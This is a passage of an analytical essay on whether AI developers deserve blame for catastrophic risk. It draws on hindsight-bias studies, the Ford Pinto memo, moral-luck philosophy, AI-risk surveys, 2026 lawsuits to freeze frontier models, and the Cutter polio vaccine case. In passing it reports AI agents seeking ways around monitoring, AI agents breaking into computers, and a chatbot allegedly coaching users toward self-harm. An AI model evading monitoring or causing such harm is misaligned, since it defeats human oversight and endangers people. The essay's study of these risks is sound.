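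The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. Another experiment by Baron and Hershey made that explanation less plausible by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The bias appeared even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count.

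Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied the problem in a setting closer to corporate liability. They had 76 Stanford students listen to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator could raise the bridge in winter if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. This precaution would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

The students applied a rule that American courts take from Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

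B < P × L

With these figures, the city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. One group acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24% wanted to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. For about half of these jurors, the recording included a judge's warning about hindsight and an instruction to imagine other ways events could have gone, but these made no difference.

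The gap does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the likelihood of things that have not happened yet, which would mean the committee was too relaxed. According to the testimony, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. That record seems to favour the committee. Nobody has a 60-year record for frontier AI, so people may judge its developers too leniently today and, for the same reason, too harshly after a disaster.

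### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto may be the best-known case of a company putting a price on its customers' lives. Later knowledge also changed how people read a document in that case.

Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) accused Ford of selling cars for seven years in which it knew hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death. According to Dowie, Ford rushed the Pinto into production to compete with Volkswagen. Crash tests before production showed its engineers that a rear-end collision would easily rupture the fuel system, but the factory machinery was already tooled and executives went ahead.

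The most notorious evidence was a 1973 Ford memo that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the dollar value of the deaths and injuries they would prevent. *Ford Pinto* (2006), an account on engineering.com, shows the calculation.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
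| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

This is Hand's rule again, with a burden of about $137 million against an expected loss of $49.5 million. The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. At about $690,000 per death, with everything else in the memo unchanged, the modification would have broken even.

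Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, showed in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, that the usual account of this sum is mostly wrong. In that account, Ford used it to decide that paying the Pinto's victims was cheaper than fixing the car. The memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. Its total of 12.5 million vehicles could not have been Pintos alone, since Ford built only a little over three million of them. The $49.5 million was an estimate of the benefit to society, not of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The value of $200,000 per death came from the federal road safety regulator.

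Ford prepared the memo for that regulator about three years after the Pinto went on sale, as an argument about a proposed rule, so nobody could have used it to design the car. Schwartz also put the number of deaths in rear-end Pinto fires at 27, whereas Dowie had estimated at least 500.

Schwartz did not clear Ford completely. The crash tests were real, and Schwartz thought it plausible that Ford had rejected improvements because of their cost, knowing that this would make some deaths more likely. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* notes that the Pinto could not pass part of a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in rear impacts at 30 miles per hour, though that limit was not yet in force. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for small cars of its time, but its record on rear-end fires was worse than average. A fair verdict might be that Ford sold a car with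 a known weakness that it could have reduced cheaply, which is serious but much less so than calculating that it would be profitable to let people burn.

The courts disagreed about how bad Ford's conduct was. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy whom a Pinto fire had severely burned, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with homicide after three teenage girls died, and a jury acquitted the company. The trial was moved some fifty miles from its original county because Ford argued that it could not get a fair hearing there. The law professor Epstein wrote in 1980 that a steady stream of hostile publicity had inflamed feelings before the trial.

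Schwartz's correction has not stopped people from repeating the story. A columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, retracted a reference to exploding Pintos after a Ford manager pointed to Schwartz's article. But Fortune (2015) reported that Ford had calculated it would be cheaper to pay injury claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a chapter of an AI safety textbook, repeats the claim that Ford expected lawsuits to cost less than recalls based on its own calculations, and cites Dowie. It lists cigarettes, the Pinto and the opioid OxyContin as examples of corporate indifference, and warns that competition could lead AI developers to release systems they know to be risky.

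Their warning does not depend on the Pinto, and the accurate version of the case may support it better. A company under pressure from a rival discovered a flaw during testing shortly before release, when a fix would have taken money and time. An AI developer could easily be in that position even if nobody there wrote a memo putting a price on a life.

### How jurors treat companies that calculate

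Hastie and Viscusi think Ford deserves some credit for the memo. They accept that Ford may have undervalued safety, but they want companies to weigh costs against risks explicitly, and they worry that jurors punish companies for doing so. Their evidence that jurors do this is thin, mainly a newspaper article based on interviews with jurors after trials.

Viscusi later tested the idea on nearly 500 people eligible for jury service in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. When the company placed a higher value on life, jurors tended to award higher damages, perhaps because they took the larger figure as a starting point.

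In their own experiment on hindsight, Hastie and Viscusi gave 277 citizens and 95 state judges a case about a railway. A safety agency had ordered it to stop running freight trains until it repaired a stretch of track. Some participants decided, before any accident, whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept running legally and that an accident had polluted a river, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Among the citizens, 33% decided against the railway before the accident and 67% after it. Among the judges, the figures were 15% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

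The researchers also varied the size of the loss. Repairs to prevent the accident would have cost $2.3 million. Among citizens, 68% wanted to punish the railway when the accident did $24 million of damage, and 66% did when the damage was $240,000, about a tenth of what the repairs would have cost. Under Hand's rule, the railway would not have been negligent in the second case even if the accident had been certain.

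One reason for caution is that Exxon helped to fund the research a few years after a jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Another is that the judges were about to attend a course in law and economics, so they may have been unusually comfortable with this kind of calculation. The jurors' hostility also need not be a mistake. Hand's rule adds up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them, so someone can understand the arithmetic and still object to a company that saves money by endangering other people.

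### Moral luck

To call either effect a bias is to assume that the outcome should not affect the judgment. Some philosophers doubt this, at least for blame. Moral luck is the way blame seems to depend on things outside a person's control. Bernard Williams coined the term in a 1976 paper, and Thomas Nagel replied the same year.

Nagel imagines two drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One hits a pedestrian, while the other finds the pavement empty. Most people blame the first driver more, but the only difference between them is where the pedestrian was, which neither driver controlled. Most people also believe that we can't blame someone for what they don't control. Nagel thought we cannot easily give up either belief. If we discount everything a person doesn't control, we have to discount their temperament and circumstances too, which may leave very little to blame them for.

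Williams's main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, and that if he fails as a painter, he will have had no justification. An injury on the voyage would be a different sort of bad luck, because it would end the project without showing that he was wrong about his talent. Williams adds that even success need not justify the choice to the family he left. An AI executive who hopes that medical cures will vindicate a dangerous project is in a similar position. The cures might justify the gamble to the executive, but the people exposed to it might still have a complaint.

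The most common reply to Nagel is that luck affects what we know about people and how we treat them, but not how blameworthy they are. We usually can't see how careless a driver was, and a dead pedestrian is some evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey accept this, and add that punishing people more for worse consequences may set a clearer example for others. Neither point implies that the lucky drunk driver is a better person than the one who kills. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the driver who kills is responsible for more things but is not more to blame.

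Defenders of outcome-sensitive blame answer that this leaves too much out. Williams pointed out that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not, and that we would think badly of him if he felt nothing. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that because people take credit for the good results of their choices, including the lucky ones, they must also accept the bad results. His argument applies to companies too, since a firm that keeps the profits from a successful gamble can hardly call it unfair to have to pay for a failed one.

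Many people seem to side with these defenders. In Aiyer and colleagues' replication, participants rated whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, and their average was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The law also partly supports the defenders. The instructions that Hastie and Viscusi gave their jurors allowed punitive damages for recklessness only if the danger had come about.

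Honoré's argument is persuasive about what a company owes after an accident, such as compensation and an apology. It is much less persuasive about whether the company should have taken the risk, because nobody can know the outcome when making that decision. Critics of AI developers mostly want to know whether the companies should be doing what they are doing now, and on that question the reply to Nagel seems right.

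### Verdicts that are too harsh, and gambles that succeed

Hindsight is most likely to distort judgments about whether the older firms should have known of a danger and whether the benefit seemed worth the risk at the time, and least likely to distort judgments about deceit. Even if cigarettes had turned out to be harmless, the tobacco companies would still have told the public things they did not believe. The case against them also rests on what they wrote at the time, so it requires less guesswork about what they could have foreseen. Ford has a better claim to have been judged too harshly, because much of its reputation rests on a memo about something else.

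A good outcome, however, is only weak evidence in a company's favour. Suppose an observer cannot tell whether a project carried a 1% or a 25% risk of catastrophe, and thinks the two equally likely. If the catastrophe happens, the observer's confidence that the risk was 25% should rise from 50% to 96%, because 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96. If it does not happen, that confidence should fall only to 43%, because 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.99) = 0.43. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no systematic way of deciding when an outcome is evidence of the quality of a decision.

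If Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is roughly right, AI will most likely not destroy humanity. That outcome wouldn't show that the worriers were foolish or the companies prudent, though people will be tempted to conclude both. Near misses would be better evidence, because they show how much of the safety came from precautions and how much from luck.

The risk of extinction also reverses the usual effect of hindsight. People judge tobacco companies after the harm, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to judge its developers, so anyone who looks back on the risk will have survived it and will tend to think it was small.

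A lesser disaster would have the opposite effect. Anthropic's prospectus lists so many risks that after almost any accident somebody could find a paragraph that reads like a prediction of it. Readers would then treat that paragraph as the one that mattered, as Fischhoff's students did with the sentence about British officers.

The obvious precaution is to record judgments before the outcome is known, because people don't reliably remember them afterward. Fischhoff describes a study in which participants estimated the chances of events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, when they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. For an AI release, the record would need to include the developer's estimate of the risk, the precautions it rejected, and why it rejected them. A regulator could then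 review a random sample of releases and look for unjustified risks that happened to end well.

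## Blame before any catastrophe has happened

When the heads of the cigarette companies met in December 1953, nobody disputed that lung cancer was killing more people every year, only whether cigarettes were the cause. With an AI catastrophe, people dispute whether the deaths will ever happen. Tobacco companies had evidence about harm already under way, while AI developers have forecasts, and serious people's forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

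This difference applies only to catastrophic risks. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the allegation is true, this is an ordinary corporate hazard with victims, and the absence of a larger disaster does not excuse it.

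### What a developer can know

By the mid-1950s researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. A cigarette company could therefore know roughly how much more often its customers would die, though not which ones. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is a degree of belief, because there is no record of many civilisations building advanced AI from which to calculate a rate. People reach such estimates by arguing about how future systems will behave and by extrapolating from smaller incidents.

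Blame depends on whether AI developers know of evidence that would lead a reasonable person to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. They do not know that their work will end in catastrophe, and knowing that it might is not enough for blame, since almost anything might. An inspector who finds water seeping through a dam knows of such evidence, even if the dam goes on to stand for another century.

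### Whether a risk wrongs anyone

Suppose a driver passes a school at 60 miles per hour as the pupils are leaving. He hits no one, and none of the pupils notices. Nearly everyone thinks he acted badly, but philosophers disagree about whether he wronged the pupils.

Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury it leads to. People have an interest in their chances as well as in how things turn out, just as a lottery ticket is worth something before the draw even if it loses. On this view, the driver harmed every pupil near the road, because each was worse off while the car was passing.

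It is hard to say what the pupils lost, though, since their day went on exactly as it would have anyway. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, has argued against treating risk as a harm in its own right, partly because the size of a risk depends on what people know. An observer who could track the car and every child might have worked out that nobody would be hit, and for that observer there was no risk. Finkelstein's view also seems to count too much as harm. A careful driver exposes the pupils to a small risk, so she has to say that he harms them too, though only slightly and with good reason.

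John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), bases the complaint on autonomy. If someone hides traps in a field, the people who cross it have fewer safe routes, even if they miss every trap and never learn about them. Oberdiek thinks people need a decent range of safe options to direct their own lives, so taking those options away can wrong them without injuring them. On this view, the speeding driver took away the pupils' option of stepping safely off the kerb. Oberdiek also measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, which answers Perry's argument about an all-knowing observer.

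But the driver took it away for about three seconds, from children who mostly didn't want to use it. That loss seems too small to explain what was so wrong with his driving. Oberdiek's argument is more persuasive about AI, because a pupil can wait for the car to pass, while people who live alongside a dangerous AI project for years have nowhere safer to go.

Heidi Hurd's *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996) defends nearly the opposite view, that people have a right against injury but no right against risk. On this view, the driver is to blame for being willing to risk children's lives, but he has violated nobody's rights. This fits the feeling that nothing happened to the pupils. But it gives the driver less guidance beforehand, because he can't find out whether he will violate anyone's rights until he has passed the school. The view is even stranger when applied to extinction, because the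 violation would be complete only when nobody was left to complain of it.

Consequentialists usually judge the act by its expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it is. If driving like this has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a child, then 20,000 such drives will on average kill one child, and saving each driver perhaps half a minute does not justify that. This approach best explains why the driving was wrong, but it requires an estimate of the probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people works out at 80 million expected deaths, and a one in a million chance at 8,000. Someone could therefore condemn almost any new technology by making up a small probability of catastrophe.

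The four accounts therefore disagree about whether the pupils have a complaint, but the driver isn't blameless under any of them. An AI developer can't escape blame merely by pointing out that nobody has died in a catastrophe yet. It can, however, point out that the driver knew there was a school, whereas some people who disagree with the developer's critics think AI poses no comparable danger.

### The forecasts and the dissent

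AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one from October 2023, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered questions. Nearly half of them, 1,321, estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The wording also covers futures in which everyone survives but people no longer run the world, so the figures aren't estimates of extinction alone.

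The estimates are also sensitive to phrasing. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, the median doubled to 10%, even though AI can't be more likely to ruin humanity in one particular way than in any way at all.

The survey's 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents. Alexander reports that more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Concern may have risen less than the previous year's figure of 5% suggests, because one of the 2023 wordings had already produced a median of 10%.

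Worried researchers might also be keener to fill in such a survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Self-selection can matter, though. When audience members at a Harvard event on AI and existential risk answered nearly the same question, their median before the event was between 40% and 60%. Grace complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

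A more serious weakness is that skill at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting humanity's future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers to estimate this risk. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of human estimates. But the models learned from largely overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is closer to one estimate repeated than to 241 separate ones.

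The sceptics include some of the field's most distinguished people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried. He also runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, so people with a financial interest in AI can hold either opinion. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, attributes the warnings to the ideologies of the technology world. That may explain why people in the industry believe the warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* share Kayser-Bril's worry that speculative scenarios draw attention from present harms. This worry is about priorities, so someone who accepts the 10% estimate could still share it.

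An AI catastrophe is speculative in the sense that none has happened. Since the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, it has become harder to call it speculative in the sense that there is no evidence for it. The step from a break-in to the end of civilisation still rests on argument rather than observation, and most of the reasonable disagreement is about that step.

People closest to the work have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop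 frontier development. These reports don't settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%, but they make it difficult for a developer to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of outsiders.

### Blame when experts disagree

Suppose the driver is on an unfamiliar road with two passengers. One says there is a school around the next bend, and the other says it closed years ago. The driver thinks the second passenger is probably right but gives the first a 10% chance.

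The driver should slow down. Slowing would delay him by half a minute, and if the first passenger is right, speeding could kill a child. Blame here depends on whether the warning is credible, how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution is. The passengers don't have to agree, and the school doesn't have to be more likely open than closed. A 10% chance of a school would be a much weaker reason to take the precaution if the only one available were to abandon the car and never drive again.

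How far disagreement about a hazard excuses a company depends partly on where the disagreement came from. The cigarette companies paid for research meant to keep open the question of whether smoking was harmful, so they helped create the doubt they cited in their defense. Most of the doubt about AI catastrophe is sincere, and much of it comes from academics whom no developer pays. A developer that relies on this doubt is therefore less blameworthy than Philip Morris was.

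A firm that doesn't share the doubt is in a worse position. The driver can't excuse himself by citing the passenger who says the school has closed if he believes there is a 10% chance that it is open. What people deserve blame for depends heavily on what they believed when they acted, so a firm should be judged by at least the level of risk it estimated itself, even if others estimated less.

The estimate must still be the firm's, and it must measure the relevant risk. A chief executive's remark in an interview isn't a corporate finding, although a warning in a prospectus comes closer. Dario Amodei's figures are also vaguer than people tend to assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He later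 gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Both descriptions could cover disasters well short of extinction.

Holding each firm only to its own estimate of the risk would reward firms that never make one. A fairer standard would hold each firm to its own estimate or the lowest one a reasonable developer could reach on the same evidence, whichever is higher, so that a firm couldn't escape blame by refusing to consider the question. A firm may lower its estimate when it learns something reassuring, but a drop that follows a lawsuit rather than new evidence deserves suspicion.

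### Courts and threatened harm

The law is divided in much the same way as the philosophers. Police can fine the driver, and prosecutors can charge people with reckless endangerment, without showing that anyone got hurt. But an unhurt pupil who sued the driver for negligence would lose, because negligence requires damage. In 1997 the US Supreme Court similarly refused damages to Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter whose work had regularly covered him in asbestos dust, because he feared disease but did not have one.

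A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and requiring the owner to remove the waste, though the site had not yet injured anyone. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. That is close to an expected-harm view, and it would help anyone suing over the risk of extinction if other courts adopted it.

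Courts are more cautious when the evidence is weaker. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered the case of a company dumping mine waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior. The judges could not find that harm was more likely than not. They refused to shut the plant at once but told the company to end the discharge within a reasonable time. An even closer precedent is a 2008 suit by two men to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator they feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that the remaining plaintiff had no right to sue over a speculative fear of future harm.

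The physicists running the collider said it was safe, whereas the plaintiffs suing AI developers can quote the defendants' own warnings. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs write of the companies' warnings in general, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's 25%, Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

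These admissions vary in quality. Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Mark Zuckerberg, in the passage the plaintiffs quote, only acknowledges "many important concerns" about misuse and control. The plaintiffs say that the defendants themselves assign intolerably high odds to extreme devastation, but this fairly describes only some of these executives.

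The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair business practice. The plaintiffs do not have to wait for the practice to do its damage. They name five practices, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- building AI systems that improve themselves
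- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with the health or property of the community at large.

The nonprofits want an order barring each defendant from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A separate order would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

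To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which is awkward when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. The claim seems designed to fit a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that an organisation could sue on roughly this ground, provided the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

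Lawyers had doubts about the approach before the nonprofits filed, as the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast* indicates. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the injunction is much harder to justify, partly because the 63-page complaint tends to equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft will do either, and they manage the risk by testing and monitoring. The reply is presumably that some AI agents, unlike aircraft, have looked for ways around the monitoring.

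A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means and then supervise five of the world's largest research programmes. If a new model is better at chemistry but worse at programming, it isn't obvious whether releasing it would break the order. The hacking claims are easier for a court to handle because they concern identifiable intrusions, which it could forbid without ruling on the probability of extinction.

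Florida has made a narrower request, which a judge can grant more easily than a freeze. In September 2026 its attorney general sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, so the request may have had some effect without a ruling. But slowing down also carries legal risks. That same month, another group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

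By mid-November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit. No defendant had filed a response, but that means little because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint. Meta declined to comment.

### Whether early warning strengthens the duty to act

An early warning usually has less evidence behind it, which weakens the case for the most drastic measures. A cigarette company that kept selling after the Surgeon General's 1964 report knew much more about its victims than any AI developer knows about a future catastrophe. So a developer that continues after honestly weighing the evidence is, so far, less to blame than the cigarette company was.

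Precautions are also more valuable before a catastrophe has happened. By 1954 many smokers were addicted, and some already had cancers that would kill them, so even complete honesty from the companies would have come too late to save them. An AI catastrophe has not yet harmed anyone, so all of that harm can still be avoided. A developer can also delay a model more easily before millions of people and businesses depend on it.

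AI developers also have more power than anyone else to settle the dispute about the forecasts, because they own the models, the computers and the records of failed tests. If a man lending his neighbour a ladder suspects that a rung is cracked, he may still be free to lend it, but he has to check the rung first. Similarly, a developer that has doubts about its own system has to test it, let outsiders test it, and hold it back while the results are bad.

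The duty to take these measures is stronger than it was for the firms that acted too late, because the measures are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and they are worthwhile even if the sceptics are right. Giving up frontier development permanently would sacrifice much more if the danger proved to be small, so it needs better evidence than a survey with a median of 5% or 10%. But a developer that declines to gather such evidence can't then defend itself by saying that the danger is unproved.

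## Medicines and vaccines as closer precedents

Drug companies must look for evidence of danger before they sell a drug, and they usually find some. Chemotherapy kills a small share of the patients who receive it, and even aspirin can cause fatal bleeding. The companies know this, and hardly anyone thinks they are wrong to sell these drugs.

If AI is as useful as its developers expect, medicines are a closer analogy than cigarettes. Two of the six premises behind the tobacco verdict, knowledge and harm, hold for almost every drug. People approve of most drugs anyway, because the benefit is worth the risk and the patient has accepted the risk after a warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks the best analogy for AI, at least for now, is "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. This comparison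 is more flattering to AI developers than the one with tobacco, but under it they would also have to meet the conditions that drug companies do.

### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955, five American companies released several million doses of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which they made by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Two weeks later, vaccinated children in California and Idaho were developing polio and spreading it to others (Offit 2005, *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*). Investigators found that one of the five companies, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, had failed to kill all the virus in its vaccine.

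*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that around 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine and that about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. It counts 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Offit also reports 10 deaths, but says 200 people were paralysed and another 70,000 had mild polio. Some of the victims had never had the vaccine. *Medicine*, Time's report on the later trial, counted 125 cases among close contacts, mostly relatives.

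*Vaccine Hesitancy* notes that the contaminated batches had passed the mandatory safety tests. Salk soon worked out that poor filtering had left cell debris in the vaccine, which shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. The tests were not sensitive enough to detect the virus that survived. A manufacturer whose batches kept failing could also discard them and sell the ones that passed, without telling the government. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book on the disaster, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process they were using as one of the causes.

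Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had seen monkeys become paralysed after she injected them with samples of Cutter's vaccine, but the government licensed it anyway.

The families of Anne Gottsdanker, who was paralysed in both legs, and Randy Phipps, whose left arm was severely disabled, sued Cutter. Cutter's lawyers showed that all five manufacturers had struggled to kill the virus reliably, and the jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent "under the conditions prevailing at the time". But the judge had told the jurors that the vaccine came with an implied warranty, an unstated promise that a product is fit for its purpose. The jurors protested that this law was "extremely harsh" but voted 11 to 1 to award the families a total of $147,300.

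Cutter appealed, arguing that such liability would slow the development of new drugs. The California District Court of Appeal replied in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960) that this argument might have merit if the vaccine had merely failed to prevent polio, but that it had little weight when the vaccine caused the disease. An AI model that is sold for finding security flaws and breaks into strangers' computers would be close to this case.

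The jury found that Cutter was not at fault but still had to pay, whereas the tobacco comparison treats blame and liability as the same question. The verdict fits Honoré's view that whoever profits from the lucky results of a choice must also accept the unlucky ones. An AI developer could likewise have to pay for an accident that was not its fault. But it would have more trouble defending itself against a negligence claim as Cutter did, by saying it thought its process worked. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, so it could not claim to be surprised if a measurement turned out to be wrong.

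### Products that nobody can make safe

In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, published an influential rule under which a seller is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the seller took every possible care. A defect is a flaw in the product's manufacture, design or warnings that makes it more dangerous than it should be.

A comment on the rule makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe but are still worth having. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but protected people from a disease that was nearly always fatal. Such a product isn't defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives proper warnings. The exception can also cover a new drug whose safety is still uncertain, if the experience so far justifies selling it. Cutter's vaccine would not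 have qualified, because Cutter had not prepared it properly.

The duty to warn soon proved demanding. Albert Sabin's polio vaccine contained weakened live virus and, very rarely, caused polio. In the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man who had caught polio after taking the vaccine sued Wyeth, its manufacturer. The court accepted that the vaccine was unavoidably hazardous but found Wyeth liable for failing to warn him adequately, as Friedman recounts in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?* The man was about as likely to catch polio without the vaccine as from it, so a warning might reasonably have led him to decline it.

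A later case, *Reyes*, involved a child vaccinated during a local polio epidemic. A Cato Institute article objected that a warning would probably not have deterred the family. It concluded that manufacturers would now have to pay for any condition a jury blamed on a vaccine, whatever warning they gave.

An AI developer might argue that its models are unavoidably unsafe, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will behave and the benefits may be large. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, much of the danger is avoidable, and the exception would cover only what remains after a developer has done that work properly. It is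 also unclear what doing the work properly would involve, because there is no established recipe for a safe frontier model like the one a court could use to check a batch of rabies vaccine.

### What vaccine makers gained and gave up

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven several companies out of the American vaccine market, and officials feared shortages. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Someone who believes that a covered vaccine injured them must file a claim with a federal compensation programme before suing the manufacturer. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after vaccination, they generally don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

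Lawyers called special masters decide these claims, often after hearing from scientists. Offit incorrectly says that a panel of scientists, epidemiologists and clinicians decides the claims.

A claimant who is unhappy with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but it is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that this rule bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

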